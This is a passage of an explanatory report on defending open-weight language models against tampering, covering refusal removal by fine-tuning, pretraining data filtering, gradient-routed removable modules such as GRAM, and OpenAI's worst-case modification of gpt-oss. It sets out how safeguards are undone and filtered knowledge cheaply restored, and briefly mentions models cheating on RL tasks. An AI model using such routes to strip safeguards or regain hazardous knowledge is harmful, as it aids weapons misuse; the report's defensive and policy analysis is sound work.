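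Much of this evidence comes from overlapping groups of researchers. Stephen Casper helped write TamperBench, *Deep Ignorance*, and the comparison of eight unlearning methods. But he was not involved in the retest by Qi and colleagues at Princeton and Google, which reached much the same conclusion.

### Does a higher cost of misuse help?

Researchers who build these defences can reply that a safeguard can be useful without being permanent. If it makes misuse slower or more expensive, some people will give up. Qi and colleagues accept that defences may raise costs in some cases, and they compare the problem to rating a home safe. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, which helps a buyer decide what to keep in it.

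However, a burglar has to open each safe separately, whereas one person who removes a model's safeguards can publish the result for everyone else to download. People do this routinely, often for no reward, as the thousands of modified models on Hugging Face show. A defence therefore has to deter the most skilled person who is willing to share the result, which is much harder than deterring the average criminal. The defence may still delay the first modified copy, and it could matter more if hosting sites removed such copies quickly.

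Removing a safeguard costs little, and the cost is likely to fall. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. A blog post on biological risk, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, calculates how much removal must cost today if it is still to cost at least $10,000 in three years. The answer is about $27,000 if only computer hardware improves, at about 1.4 times per year. If training methods also keep improving at the pace estimated by the research group Epoch AI, the combined rate is about 4.2 times per year and the answer is about $700,000. Nobody will pay more to remove a safeguard than it would cost to train a similar model from scratch, so that cost, which is also falling, limits how much protection a safeguard can provide.

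These are rough projections. The post points out that the cost of removal might rise steeply with model size, a relationship nobody has measured. It also argues that skill is becoming less of an obstacle, since AI agents can increasingly do the engineering for someone who couldn't do it alone. That seems right, because AI already writes most of the code at leading AI companies and fine-tuning a model is a fairly ordinary programming task.

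The case for these defences is stronger when nobody is trying to break them. A company that fine-tunes a model for customer service will not run 40 searches for the most harmful settings. Hossain and colleagues tested a weakened attack of at most 64 steps, with harmful examples making up only 2% of the data. After tuning, a defence called Booster cut the resulting harmfulness score of one Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07, but the score for a Llama model was still 0.41. Many people fine-tune open models, so a defence that reliably prevented accidental damage would be worth having even if it did not stop determined attackers.

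A regulator could reasonably ask developers to protect against accidents of this kind and to test whether the protection works. But no method in TamperBench would have allowed a developer to meet a duty to release only models whose refusals survive deliberate tampering. Qi and colleagues recommend that developers state exactly which modifications a safeguard is meant to withstand and repeat each test several times. They also recommend attacks designed for the particular defence, since a safeguard tested only against standard attacks may fail against someone who studies how it works.

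## Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

The defences in TamperBench are all applied after pretraining. With data filtering, a developer removes documents on a dangerous subject before pretraining, so that the model never learns from them. In the best-known experiment, filtered models withstood more than ten times as much hostile fine-tuning as models with safeguards added later. But restoring the missing knowledge may cost less than $100, and a filtered model can use dangerous text that someone gives it.

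### The Deep Ignorance experiment

O'Brien and colleagues, who worked mainly at the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, wanted to know whether a model could stay ignorant of one subject while learning everything else. Experiments on real weapons knowledge would be risky to publish, so they used the biology questions in WMDP as a harmless proxy. Their full filter worked in four steps:

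1. A language model drew up a list of about 6,000 terms from 24,453 documents on the proxy subject.
2. A program searched more than 400 million training documents and flagged any that contained at least two of the terms. About nine in ten documents passed without further checks.
3. A classifier, which is a small model trained to sort text into categories, read each flagged document and estimated how likely it was to contain the unwanted knowledge.
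4. The researchers removed the documents that scored above a threshold and kept the rest.

Searching for words takes very little computing power. The classifier takes more, but it processed only the flagged documents, so it used an estimated 0.83% of the computation needed to train the model.

The classifier is meant to keep harmless documents from being removed, since a paper on vaccines may use many of the same words as a paper on making a virus more infectious. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their "strong" filter, which removed every flagged document, or 8.42% of the documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final part that contained more scientific text. A "weak" filter used the classifier only in the final part and removed 4.96% of the documents there.

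The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered data and one on all the data. Each model trained on 550 billion tokens. To reach that total with filtered data, the researchers used a little of the remaining text twice. Any difference between the models should therefore come from the content of the training data and not the amount.

WMDP had to be corrected first, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on its biology questions, well above chance. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868. They also built a second test of 1,076 questions that never shows the model the choices side by side. It compares the probability the model gives to each answer separately, which makes it harder to guess correctly by comparing the choices.

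The filtered models did no better than chance on the second test. They did worse than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice questions, as intended, though circuit breaking lowered the score further. The researchers found no loss on 53 other academic subjects or on tests of common sense and reading. They caution that removing so much text may have effects that standard benchmarks do not detect.

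Then they fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of text about the proxy subject, over roughly 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this better than any model whose safeguards came after pretraining. The researchers did find one weakness. Directly altering the models' internal activity raised scores on the multiple-choice test but not on the second test, so it may have made the models better at guessing without giving them any knowledge.

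### Why missing knowledge is harder to restore

Ordinary encyclopaedia articles were enough to undo circuit breaking because it had only hidden the knowledge. A filtered model lacks that knowledge, so an attacker has to supply the facts and train the model to learn them, which usually means showing it each fact more than once and in different words.

The attacker therefore needs suitable text as well as computing power, which is cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one full fine-tuning run from *Deep Ignorance* would take about ten hours on a single high-end processor and cost about $50. They treat 10,000 steps as roughly enough to restore the lost performance, while O'Brien and colleagues present the same number as a measure of the models' resistance to fine-tuning. Both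 descriptions are consistent with a model that relearns slowly, but the estimated cost is too low to be much of an obstacle.

Obtaining the right text may be a bigger obstacle. WMDP's creators spent over $200,000 on their datasets and questions, which are fairly harmless. Collecting accurate text on how to build a weapon could demand more expertise, and O'Brien and colleagues think the effort might become the main barrier. They also admit that nobody understands how good the text must be for fine-tuning to work. But one skilled group could do the work and publish the result, as with removed refusals.

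The researchers also had a language model rewrite the biology documents to contain false information, and added the results to the training data. This gave no clear improvement over filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even false information made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

Filtering seems to keep dangerous facts out of a model but not to prevent harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and otherwise harmful text, and found that these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. Their explanation is that a model needs precise information, found in only a small share of documents, to answer a virology question, but needs no such information to be insulting or to agree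 to a harmful request. A developer who filters out dangerous biology therefore still needs refusal training for other harms.

### Dangerous text supplied by the user

O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model can still answer questions by using a passage it is given. Combining filtering with circuit breaking prevented this until the researchers also fine-tuned the model.

This weakness matters more as people connect models to search tools. Someone who runs an open-weight model can attach a search engine or a folder of scientific papers, and the model's developer cannot stop them. A company that hosts a filtered model could benefit from the same property by keeping sensitive documents in a separate database that only trusted users can access.

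How much such a model would help is uncertain. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone with a search tool could look up the answer without a model. Casper and colleagues add that human experts find answers in their field better than non-experts do, so a model ignorant of biology may also be poor at researching it. They know of no direct test of this in large models. The passages in *Deep Ignorance* were abstracts that made the answer trivial to find. Planning a long project from dozens of papers, some of them wrong, would be much harder for an ignorant model and is closer to what a weapon-maker would need.

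In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, Kyle O'Brien says he does not think filtering is enough and worries that companies treat it as a robust solution. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a time but to fail as models become more capable. He thinks a robust safeguard would also have to stop a model from reasoning about dangerous material that users give it, and nobody knows how to build one that survives tampering.

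### Does filtering work better on larger models?

Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Researchers have not published a comparable experiment at that scale, because it would mean pretraining a model that large at least twice. Instead, they have trained series of small models and looked for a trend as size increases.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. Models this small contain too little knowledge of weapons for a useful test, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology. They also compared removing whole documents with removing individual tokens. For example, an article about an indoor farm might mention salmonella in one sentence. A document filter must keep or discard the whole article, whereas a token filter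 can hide the few medical words and leave the rest for training.

The researchers measured the effect as a slowdown in training. If a filtered model trained with computation *C* predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a smaller amount *C*′, the slowdown is *C*/*C*′. For the largest models, it was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token filtering, and both figures grew with model size. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, the most closely related subject the researchers wanted to keep, but not in less related ones.

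Token filtering also left the model easier to control. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained on data with medical tokens removed learned this better than the unfiltered model. The model trained on data with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

The gain in tamper resistance was smaller. Restoring medical ability to the largest model took 13 times as many tokens after token filtering as after a standard unlearning method, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. *Deep Ignorance* also filtered whole documents, so its tenfold advantage may not hold for other subjects, models or measures.

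*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) went further by combining filtering with active suppression. The researchers removed the most strongly medical documents from the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step on some of the removed documents to raise the model's error on medical text instead of lowering it. This reversed training badly damages a finished model, but spreading it through pretraining limited the harm to the model's knowledge of other subjects.

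The table shows how many million tokens of medical text each model needed to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. Glarou and Jaggi applied the unlearning method to a model they had already filtered.

| Method | 113 million weights | 521 million weights | 1.03 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
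| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 0.39 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

Suppression made the largest model about 20 times as resistant as document filtering alone, and its advantage grew with model size. But 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, were enough to undo document filtering. *Deep Ignorance* used 3,000 times as much text. Much of the gap probably comes from how recovery was measured. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and vocabulary, before it learns enough medicine to answer a question correctly. The models in *DETER* were also smaller, and medicine is a much broader subject than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. Tamper-resistance figures therefore mean little without a statement of what the attacker had to recover.

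The evidence on filtering is mixed for the largest models. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with model size, but larger models may also learn more from the fragments that a filter misses. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, learned basic French from occasional phrases in its English training documents. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether more capable models will need much more thorough filters, and whether such models could work out dangerous facts from harmless ones.

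### What AI companies have reported

Anthropic tested filtering on its own pretraining data in 2025. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model trained on the remaining text scored 30.8% on WMDP questions, compared with 33.7% for an unfiltered model. The company described this as a 33% reduction, because it counted only the part of each score above the 25% that guessing would give:

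(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

The unfiltered model was not much better than chance, so the experiment provides little evidence about how filtering would affect a model that knows the subject well. Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in other abilities at that setting. They didn't test whether fine-tuning could restore the missing knowledge.

The researchers found that a classifier that does well in testing can still filter poorly. Their most accurate method, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was too expensive to run on all the data, so they tried using it to recheck documents that a cheaper classifier had flagged. The combination slightly raised the model's score on the weapons questions. One possible reason is that they had measured accuracy on documents written by a language model, which may differ too much from real web pages.

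OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company filtered out some weapons-related data during pretraining. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) add in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that it also cut several biology datasets by about half. Their paper, also from OpenAI, mainly tests how dangerous others could make the model, but they also checked whether the cut mattered. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model with similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in the same way. After they trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict.

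This is evidence against halving the data, a much milder step than what O'Brien and colleagues did. Important facts appear in many documents, so half of those documents will probably still contain most of the facts. The comparison also involved two separately developed models and did not isolate the effect of the weapons filter. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can work, but that its success may depend heavily on how a developer does it.

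Outsiders can rarely check how a developer has filtered its training data. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* ranks control of training data as one of the two most important techniques for open-weight models, along with audits that have full access to the model. The institute helped produce *Deep Ignorance*, so its ranking is not independent. The institute also notes that developers who mention filtering have not published their methods or shown how well they work. Stella Biderman, who helped write *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that companies keep pretraining secret because they worry about competition and copyright.

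Developers may also use "safety filtering" to mean removing something other than dangerous knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and personal information from the pretraining data, and leaves filters for specific harms to future work. Removing that material may be worthwhile, but it would not prevent a model from learning about biological weapons.

Secrecy about filtering also creates a political problem. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, a position paper from August 2026, points out that the same methods can suppress any information that a developer or government dislikes. A keyword list that removes documents about a virus can just as easily remove documents about a massacre. If regulators require filtering, they could also require developers to publish which subjects they removed and how much text they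 removed. Developers could do this without publishing the dangerous documents or the full list of terms.

Only the developer that pretrains a model can filter its pretraining data, and only before training begins. A duty to filter would therefore fall on few companies. It would not affect models that are already public, and a company that builds on someone else's model could not comply with it.

### Models of proteins and genomes

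Some AI models learn from biological sequences instead of sentences. A protein language model learns to predict missing amino acids, the units that make up proteins, and a genome model predicts the next letter of DNA. Scientists use these models in drug development and other research, and developers usually release the weights.

Two prominent models already rely on filtering. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) explains that the makers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals and plants. The makers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out viral sequences and others on an official list of dangerous agents and toxins. These exclusions made both models worse at tasks involving viruses, but other researchers have since restored some of Evo 2's lost ability.

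Further training weakened the safeguard more for some tasks than for others. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025), Evo 2 needed less than one hour of further training on a single high-end processor to predict some excluded viral sequences as well as it predicted harmless DNA. The improvement carried over to close relatives of the viruses in the new training data but much less to distant ones. Black and colleagues restored part of another ability relevant to misuse. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect result scores 1, their modified model scored 0.59. An existing tool built for the task scored 0.8, so it would be more useful to someone who wanted that ability.

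Neither team could compare Evo 2 with an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. Maiwald and colleagues trained their own protein models with and without viral data, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights, so they could measure the effect of filtering. In one test, they had the models rank mutations by their effects and compared the rankings with laboratory results. Between the smallest model and the largest, the rank correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 with it. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 either way, so filtering had little effect on those gains.

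Fine-tuning on the excluded sequences reversed this. Maiwald and colleagues put the cost of full recovery at no more than $79, even for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it could become an obstacle for much larger models, but today's specialised biology models are small compared with chatbots. The researchers stress that their tests measure skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm.

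The availability of public data explains much of the difference from *Deep Ignorance*. Someone who wants to teach a language model about weapons has to find or write accurate text, but public databases already hold most viral sequences in the form a biology model needs. Maiwald and colleagues therefore did not count the cost of finding these sequences. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* predicts that filtering will slow or deter some people, though language models can now help others undo it.

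Restricting access to the data may offer more protection than filtering alone. When Maiwald and colleagues excluded only some families of viruses, a model with 650 million weights got worse on those families and stayed about the same on the others, so training on the other families evidently did not make up for the missing ones. If laboratories shared newly discovered sequences of the most dangerous viruses only with approved researchers, an attacker might have nothing to fine-tune on, but sequences that are already public are as hard to withdraw as model weights.

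### Why cyber skills are harder to filter

Few chatbot users would notice if the model knew nothing about making biological viruses more infectious. Hacking is different because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a test built from 430 real software flaws, divides work on each flaw into three phases: explaining what is wrong, writing a short program that triggers the flaw to prove it exists, and writing an exploit, which uses the flaw to gain access or run an attacker's code. A company fixing its own software needs the first and often the second. A filter would have to keep material on these two phases and remove material on the third, but public code collections label the second and third inconsistently.

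Keywords are little help in telling harmful text from legitimate text. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), which studies knowledge with both harmful and legitimate uses, observes that the two kinds of text share vocabulary and concepts. For example, a guide to securing a web server and a guide to breaking into one mention many of the same commands.

Even a perfect filter for hacking guides might not achieve much, because finding a flaw depends largely on reading code closely and working out what it will do with unexpected input. A model learns this from ordinary programs and bug fixes, which are among its most commercially valuable training data. *Deep Ignorance* succeeded partly because the unwanted facts came from a small share of documents, but the ability to understand code isn't confined to a similarly small set.

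Some offensive knowledge is easier to separate. Most programmers never need to know how attackers get around the protections built into operating systems, and they can write safe code without memorising the details of recently discovered flaws. Removing such material might make a model less useful to attackers without making it much less useful to everyone else. However, a capable model with internet access could look much of it up, and Casper and colleagues still list separating offensive from defensive skills as an open question.

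Other researchers try to control this knowledge without deleting it from the training data. *Mark, Don't Erase* puts a marker in front of hazardous sentences so that a model can learn to treat them differently, but the knowledge stays in the weights, where an attacker could probably reach it. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) tries to confine certain subjects, including cybersecurity, to separate parts of a model. Until one of these approaches works at scale, a legal duty to filter training data would be much easier to justify for biological weapons than for hacking.

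## Confining dangerous knowledge to parts that can be deleted

Filtering denies knowledge to everyone, including the vaccine researchers who need it. It also depends on finding the dangerous documents, because the whole model learns from any it misses. A newer approach lets the model learn the dangerous subject but confines most of that learning to a small set of weights, which the developer deletes before release. In tests on models with up to 5 billion weights, deletion worked about as well as filtering. In one smaller test, where half the training text had no labels, deletion worked better.

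### How gradient routing works

In ordinary training, every weight can learn from every document. How far each weight shifts, and in which direction, depends on its gradient, the rate at which the error changes as that weight changes. Gradient routing adds a rule about which weights may learn from which text. In its simplest form, the update to a weight *w* is

*w* ← *w* − η · *m* · *g*

where *g* is the gradient, η is a small constant that sets the size of the step, and *m* is 1 if the weight may learn from the current text and 0 if it may not. A developer could set *m* to 0 for almost the whole model whenever the text is about virology. The rest of the model would still help to predict the text, but only a few designated weights would learn from it. The developer deletes those weights after training.

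*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method. The researchers trained a model with 28 million weights on children's stories and tried to remove what it learned from stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodland. When every such story was labelled, filtering was the hardest method to undo. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more than filtering, but it also made the model worse at other stories.

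Cloud and colleagues attribute the result with missing labels to an effect they call absorption. Once the designated weights are good at predicting forest stories, they also help predict those that have no label. That leaves less error for the other weights to correct, so they learn less about forests. In another experiment, the researchers routed only the word "California" to one position in the model's internal activity. That position also became associated with Oregon and Sacramento.

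They also tried the method on virology, in a model with 700 million weights, by routing just 20 words and word fragments such as "virus" and "vaccine". Deleting the designated weights damaged the whole model, which needed brief ordinary fine-tuning to recover. After they then retrained it on two virology documents, its error on virology text was still 0.182 above the original level, compared with 0.032 on ordinary text. The virology figure was almost as high (0.171) when they excluded the 20 routed items, so the effect was not limited to those items.

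### SGTM

In December 2025, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, presented a less disruptive version called selective gradient masking, or SGTM. The original method blocked the error signal partway through the model, which also distorted what other weights learned. SGTM calculates all the gradients normally and then sets some of them to zero. It treats three kinds of text differently:

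- Text labelled as belonging to the unwanted subject updates only the designated weights.
- Text labelled as harmless passes through the model with the designated weights switched off, so that the model learns to work without them.
- Text with no clear label trains the whole model in the ordinary way.

Shilov and colleagues tested SGTM on a model with 254 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. After deleting the designated weights, they fine-tuned the model on a mixture of biology and other articles. It took 350 steps to predict biology as well as an unfiltered model. A model that had never seen the biology articles took 325 steps, and one trained without medicine, chemistry and environmental science articles as well took 350. A model that had undergone unlearning after training took only 50.

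SGTM matched the strictest filter without discarding all the medicine and chemistry, but its general performance only equalled that of an ordinary model trained with about 5% less computation. This slight weakness may also account for some of its resistance to relearning biology. When the researchers stopped training a filtered model early, so that it was only as good as SGTM at general text, the two ended up recovering biology at about the same rate.

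A separate experiment measured how much knowledge leaks into the weights the developer keeps. The researchers trained small models on stories in English and Spanish, treated Spanish as the unwanted subject and left some of the Spanish text unlabelled. In one run, the remaining weights learned about as much from 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000, a leakage of about 0.7%. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

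### GRAM

SGTM sets aside one part of a model for one subject. Gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM, which the software company AE Studio developed with Anthropic and published in July 2026, provides a separate removable part for each of several subjects. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* describes how it works. Each layer of a language model contains a large block of artificial neurons, and GRAM adds a much smaller block, called a module, for each sensitive subject. The output of the combined blocks is

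*h*ₒᵤₜ = *E*₁(*h*ᵢₙ) + *m*₂*E*₂(*h*ᵢₙ) + … + *m*ₙ*E*ₙ(*h*ᵢₙ)

where *h*ᵢₙ is the input, *E*₁ is the original block (the core), and *E*₂ to *E*ₙ are the modules. Each *m* is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off.

When the training text is about virology, the core and the virology module predict it together. The module always learns from the text, but the core and the other shared weights learn from only some of the batches, which was half of them in the main experiment. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* simplifies this by describing the general weights as frozen whenever the model learns from virology text.

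General text trains the core. In the main experiment, the training program also switched on a random module for a fifth of the general batches, so that the core would work well with or without it. After training, the developer deletes any module whose subject should be left out of the model.

### The compute ratio

The GRAM researchers needed a way to compare removal across subjects and model sizes. The raw prediction error is a poor guide because it falls quickly early in training and slowly later on, so the same difference in error can represent very different amounts of training. Like Rathi and Radford, they converted each error into an amount of training instead, although their ratio is the other way up:

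compute ratio = *s*(model's error) / *s*(baseline's final error)

The baseline is an ordinary model of the same size trained on all the data, and *s* is the number of training steps the baseline needed to reach a given error. Suppose the baseline trains for 20,000 steps, and a model without its virology module predicts virology text as well as the baseline did at step 10,000. The compute ratio is then 10,000/20,000 = 0.5.

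Even a model trained on perfectly filtered data scores well above zero, because much of a virology paper is ordinary scientific English, which a model can learn to predict from other subjects. A ratio of 0.5 therefore does not mean that the model knows half as much virology. The filtered model's score is the natural standard for judging GRAM.

### What the experiments found

In the first experiment, the researchers trained a model with 26 million weights on 2 million children's stories covering 48 topics. Four topics, including aliens and deadlines, had their own modules. The researchers gave the model the opening of a story in which a boy hears a whirring sound outside his home. With the alien module on, the model continued the story with a small glowing alien. Without the module, it wrote about tiny robots working in the fields.

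The table gives average compute ratios for four methods. LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning, trains small sets of extra weights, called adapters, on top of a frozen model. Here the frozen model was trained only on the general stories, so deleting an adapter left a filtered model. MaxEnt, an unlearning method, trains a finished model to make its predictions on the unwanted text as uncertain as possible.

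| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after hostile fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM's results were very close to those of filtering on every measure, whereas fine-tuning almost completely undid MaxEnt. LoRA seems to have removed the most knowledge, but the resulting model was also worse at general stories, so some of the difference probably comes from the model being weaker overall.

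The result depends on how much of the sensitive text the core learns from. When it learned from all of it, the ratio for topics kept rose to 1.04, but the ratio for topics removed also rose, to 0.89. When it learned from none, the ratios were 0.88 and 0.69. A developer therefore has to give up some performance to get a cleaner separation.

The second, more realistic experiment used models with 800 million weights. They were trained on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens on each of four sensitive subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. GRAM and LoRA both came close to matching filtering, and neither lost much general ability. GRAM needed only one training run to produce five versions of the model, whereas filtering needed five. GRAM's virology performance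 also stayed steady when the modules for all four subjects were active, whereas LoRA got worse at every subject when the researchers combined its adapters.

Filtering, GRAM and LoRA all held up well when the researchers fine-tuned the models on the removed subjects, but MaxEnt again lost most of its effect. The attack was mild, using about 0.5 million tokens per subject, which could be repeated up to 200 times. O'Brien and colleagues used nearly 600 times as much text against their filtered models. The GRAM researchers accept that an attacker with more data would probably recover some of the knowledge.

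The third experiment covered seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. GRAM performed similarly to filtering at every size, and larger models fell further behind their baselines on the removed subjects. Larger models also recovered less after hostile fine-tuning, but the test's design partly guaranteed this, because the attacker had 0.5 million tokens at every size while the training data grew with the model. Those tokens equalled over 20% of the smallest model's training text on each sensitive subject, but about 0.2% of the largest model's.

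The compute ratio also doesn't show a model's absolute ability in the removed subjects. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* reports that larger models were still better at those subjects than smaller ones. A regulator concerned with what a model can help someone do would need to know its actual ability, as well as how far it trails a more knowledgeable model of the same size.

### When half the labels are missing

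GRAM's advantage over filtering was clearest when the researchers removed the labels from half of the training text. In the filtering and LoRA runs, they treated unlabelled text as general text, so those models learned virology from every unlabelled virology paper. In the GRAM run, they trained the whole model on the unlabelled text with all the modules switched on.

After deletion, GRAM's compute ratio on the sensitive subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. Its ratio on general text was 0.96, slightly below filtering's 0.99. Absorption probably explains this, though the researchers have not tested it directly. They also had to make the modules much smaller than in the other experiments to get good results.

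This matters because no filter for trillions of tokens will find every dangerous document. But real filters do not miss documents at random. A classifier might catch textbook virology and consistently miss laboratory notes written in shorthand, leaving the module with few labelled examples of the material it was most important to confine there. Nobody has shown that absorption works as well with such errors, and the GRAM researchers list the question as open.

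*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026), which appeared a month before GRAM, describes a method that divides knowledge much more finely. The researchers trained a model with 1 billion weights on about 6 million Wikipedia articles and could remove each article separately. Removing an article erased most facts found only there and kept facts that also appeared elsewhere. This would suit a publisher who wants one article taken out, but it suits dangerous subjects less well, because a developer would want to remove a fact about a pathogen however many documents repeated it.

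### A public version and a vetted version

GRAM would let a developer publish a model without its virology module and keep the complete version for approved users, such as a biosecurity laboratory. With four modules, one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations. A developer who wants only one public version and one complete version would save fewer training runs, since filtering could produce those with two. LoRA could also produce both versions from a single filtered model. AE Studio (2026) reports that Dario Amodei cited the research in July 2026 when setting out Anthropic's position on open-weight models.

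A developer would not have to give up a commercially valuable ability to release the rest of the model. This could make removal easier to accept for subjects such as cybersecurity.

The complete version would need careful protection because anyone with a leaked module and the matching public model could probably restore the missing knowledge without any training. In tests, switching a module back on restored performance on its subject to roughly the baseline level. Each module in the 800-million-weight model had 49.2 million weights, or about 100 megabytes at two bytes per weight. Giving approved users access to the complete version through a hosted service would be safer than sending them the weights.

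### Adding removable parts to a finished model

GRAM has to be in place from the start of pretraining, so it cannot help with models that already exist. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to move knowledge into removable parts afterwards. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many blocks of neurons ("experts") and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. It has three main steps:

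1. Find the experts that the model uses more for hazardous text than for ordinary text, copy them, and weaken the originals.
2. Continue training so that hazardous text updates only the copies and ordinary text updates only the original experts, which gradually lose their hazardous knowledge.
3. Delete the copies and use a light form of unlearning to suppress what remains.

On a Qwen model with 35 billion weights, deletion lowered the score on WMDP's biology questions by 48.4 percentage points and changed a general-knowledge score by less than 3. The researchers then tested whether the removal would last through 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning. The biology score rose from 32.4% to 42.8%. With the best competing method, it rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original model's 83.2%.

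This is promising for developers, but the experiment does not measure how well the public model would resist hostile fine-tuning after release. Jin and colleagues put the copied experts back before the fine-tuning and deleted them again afterwards, so hazardous knowledge that resurfaced could collect in the copies. Someone who downloads the public model does not have the copies, so any relearning would take place in the remaining weights.

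It does suggest how a developer might turn a model with removable parts into a chatbot, which the GRAM researchers had left as an open question. Instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests, could spread confined knowledge into the rest of the model. The same laboratory's *Safin-1.5* (2026) applies REX to another 35-billion-weight model, with one set of removable experts for both biology and cybersecurity. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also uses gradient routing after pretraining, but to remove cheating on tasks instead of dangerous knowledge.

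### What remains unproven

Nobody has published a test of GRAM on a model with more than 5 billion weights, and Kimi K3 has more than 500 times as many. Anthropic has not used it in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will. The GRAM researchers expect that building it into commercial training would take considerable work. They measured only how well their models predict text, so they don't know how deletion would affect a model's ability to help with a real task.

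Cybersecurity is the area where predicting text differs most from doing a task. The cybersecurity module learned from academic papers on security, networks and operating systems, while the core learned from billions of tokens of ordinary code. Deleting the module made the model worse at predicting such papers, but the researchers did not test whether it could still find flaws in software. If that skill comes mainly from ordinary code, it would remain in the core after the module was deleted.

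Deletion, like filtering, also offers weaker protection when users supply the missing knowledge as text. Under a LessWrong post about GRAM by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, a reader asked whether the method would still help once models could keep learning or infer what had been removed. The reply was that the developer of a closed model could monitor what users gave it, and that an attacker would need more computation to have a model process large amounts of virology text than to use one already trained on the subject. Developers can't monitor private copies of open-weight models, so only the point about computation applies to them.

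## Testing a model as others could modify it

A developer about to release an open-weight model needs to know how much harm someone could do with it after changing it. OpenAI tried to find out before it released gpt-oss in August 2025 by modifying the model as an attacker might. Few other developers have published anything similar.

### What a test of the released version misses

Developers of open-weight models have usually reported how often a new model refuses unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues point out that this describes only the released version, which an attacker can change. In their tests, the released version of gpt-oss scored zero on a set of long questions about creating a biological threat because it refused to answer, so the score did not measure how much biology it knew. After OpenAI removed the refusals and trained the model further, it scored higher than human experts,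 who got about 20%.

Testing a modified version of a model comes closer to measuring the most an attacker could get from it. The tester removes the model's refusals and may also train it to do better at a dangerous task. The result still depends on the tester's skill and budget, since a better-equipped attacker might get more. Che and colleagues compare this kind of testing to structural engineering, where buildings have to withstand several times their expected load.

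### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, access to specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million. This attacker could retrain gpt-oss extensively but could not build an equivalent model from scratch. They first made a version that almost never refused requests and was about as capable as the original. They then trained one version, with access to a web browser, to be as good as possible at biology, and another to be as good as possible at hacking. OpenAI did not release any of these versions.

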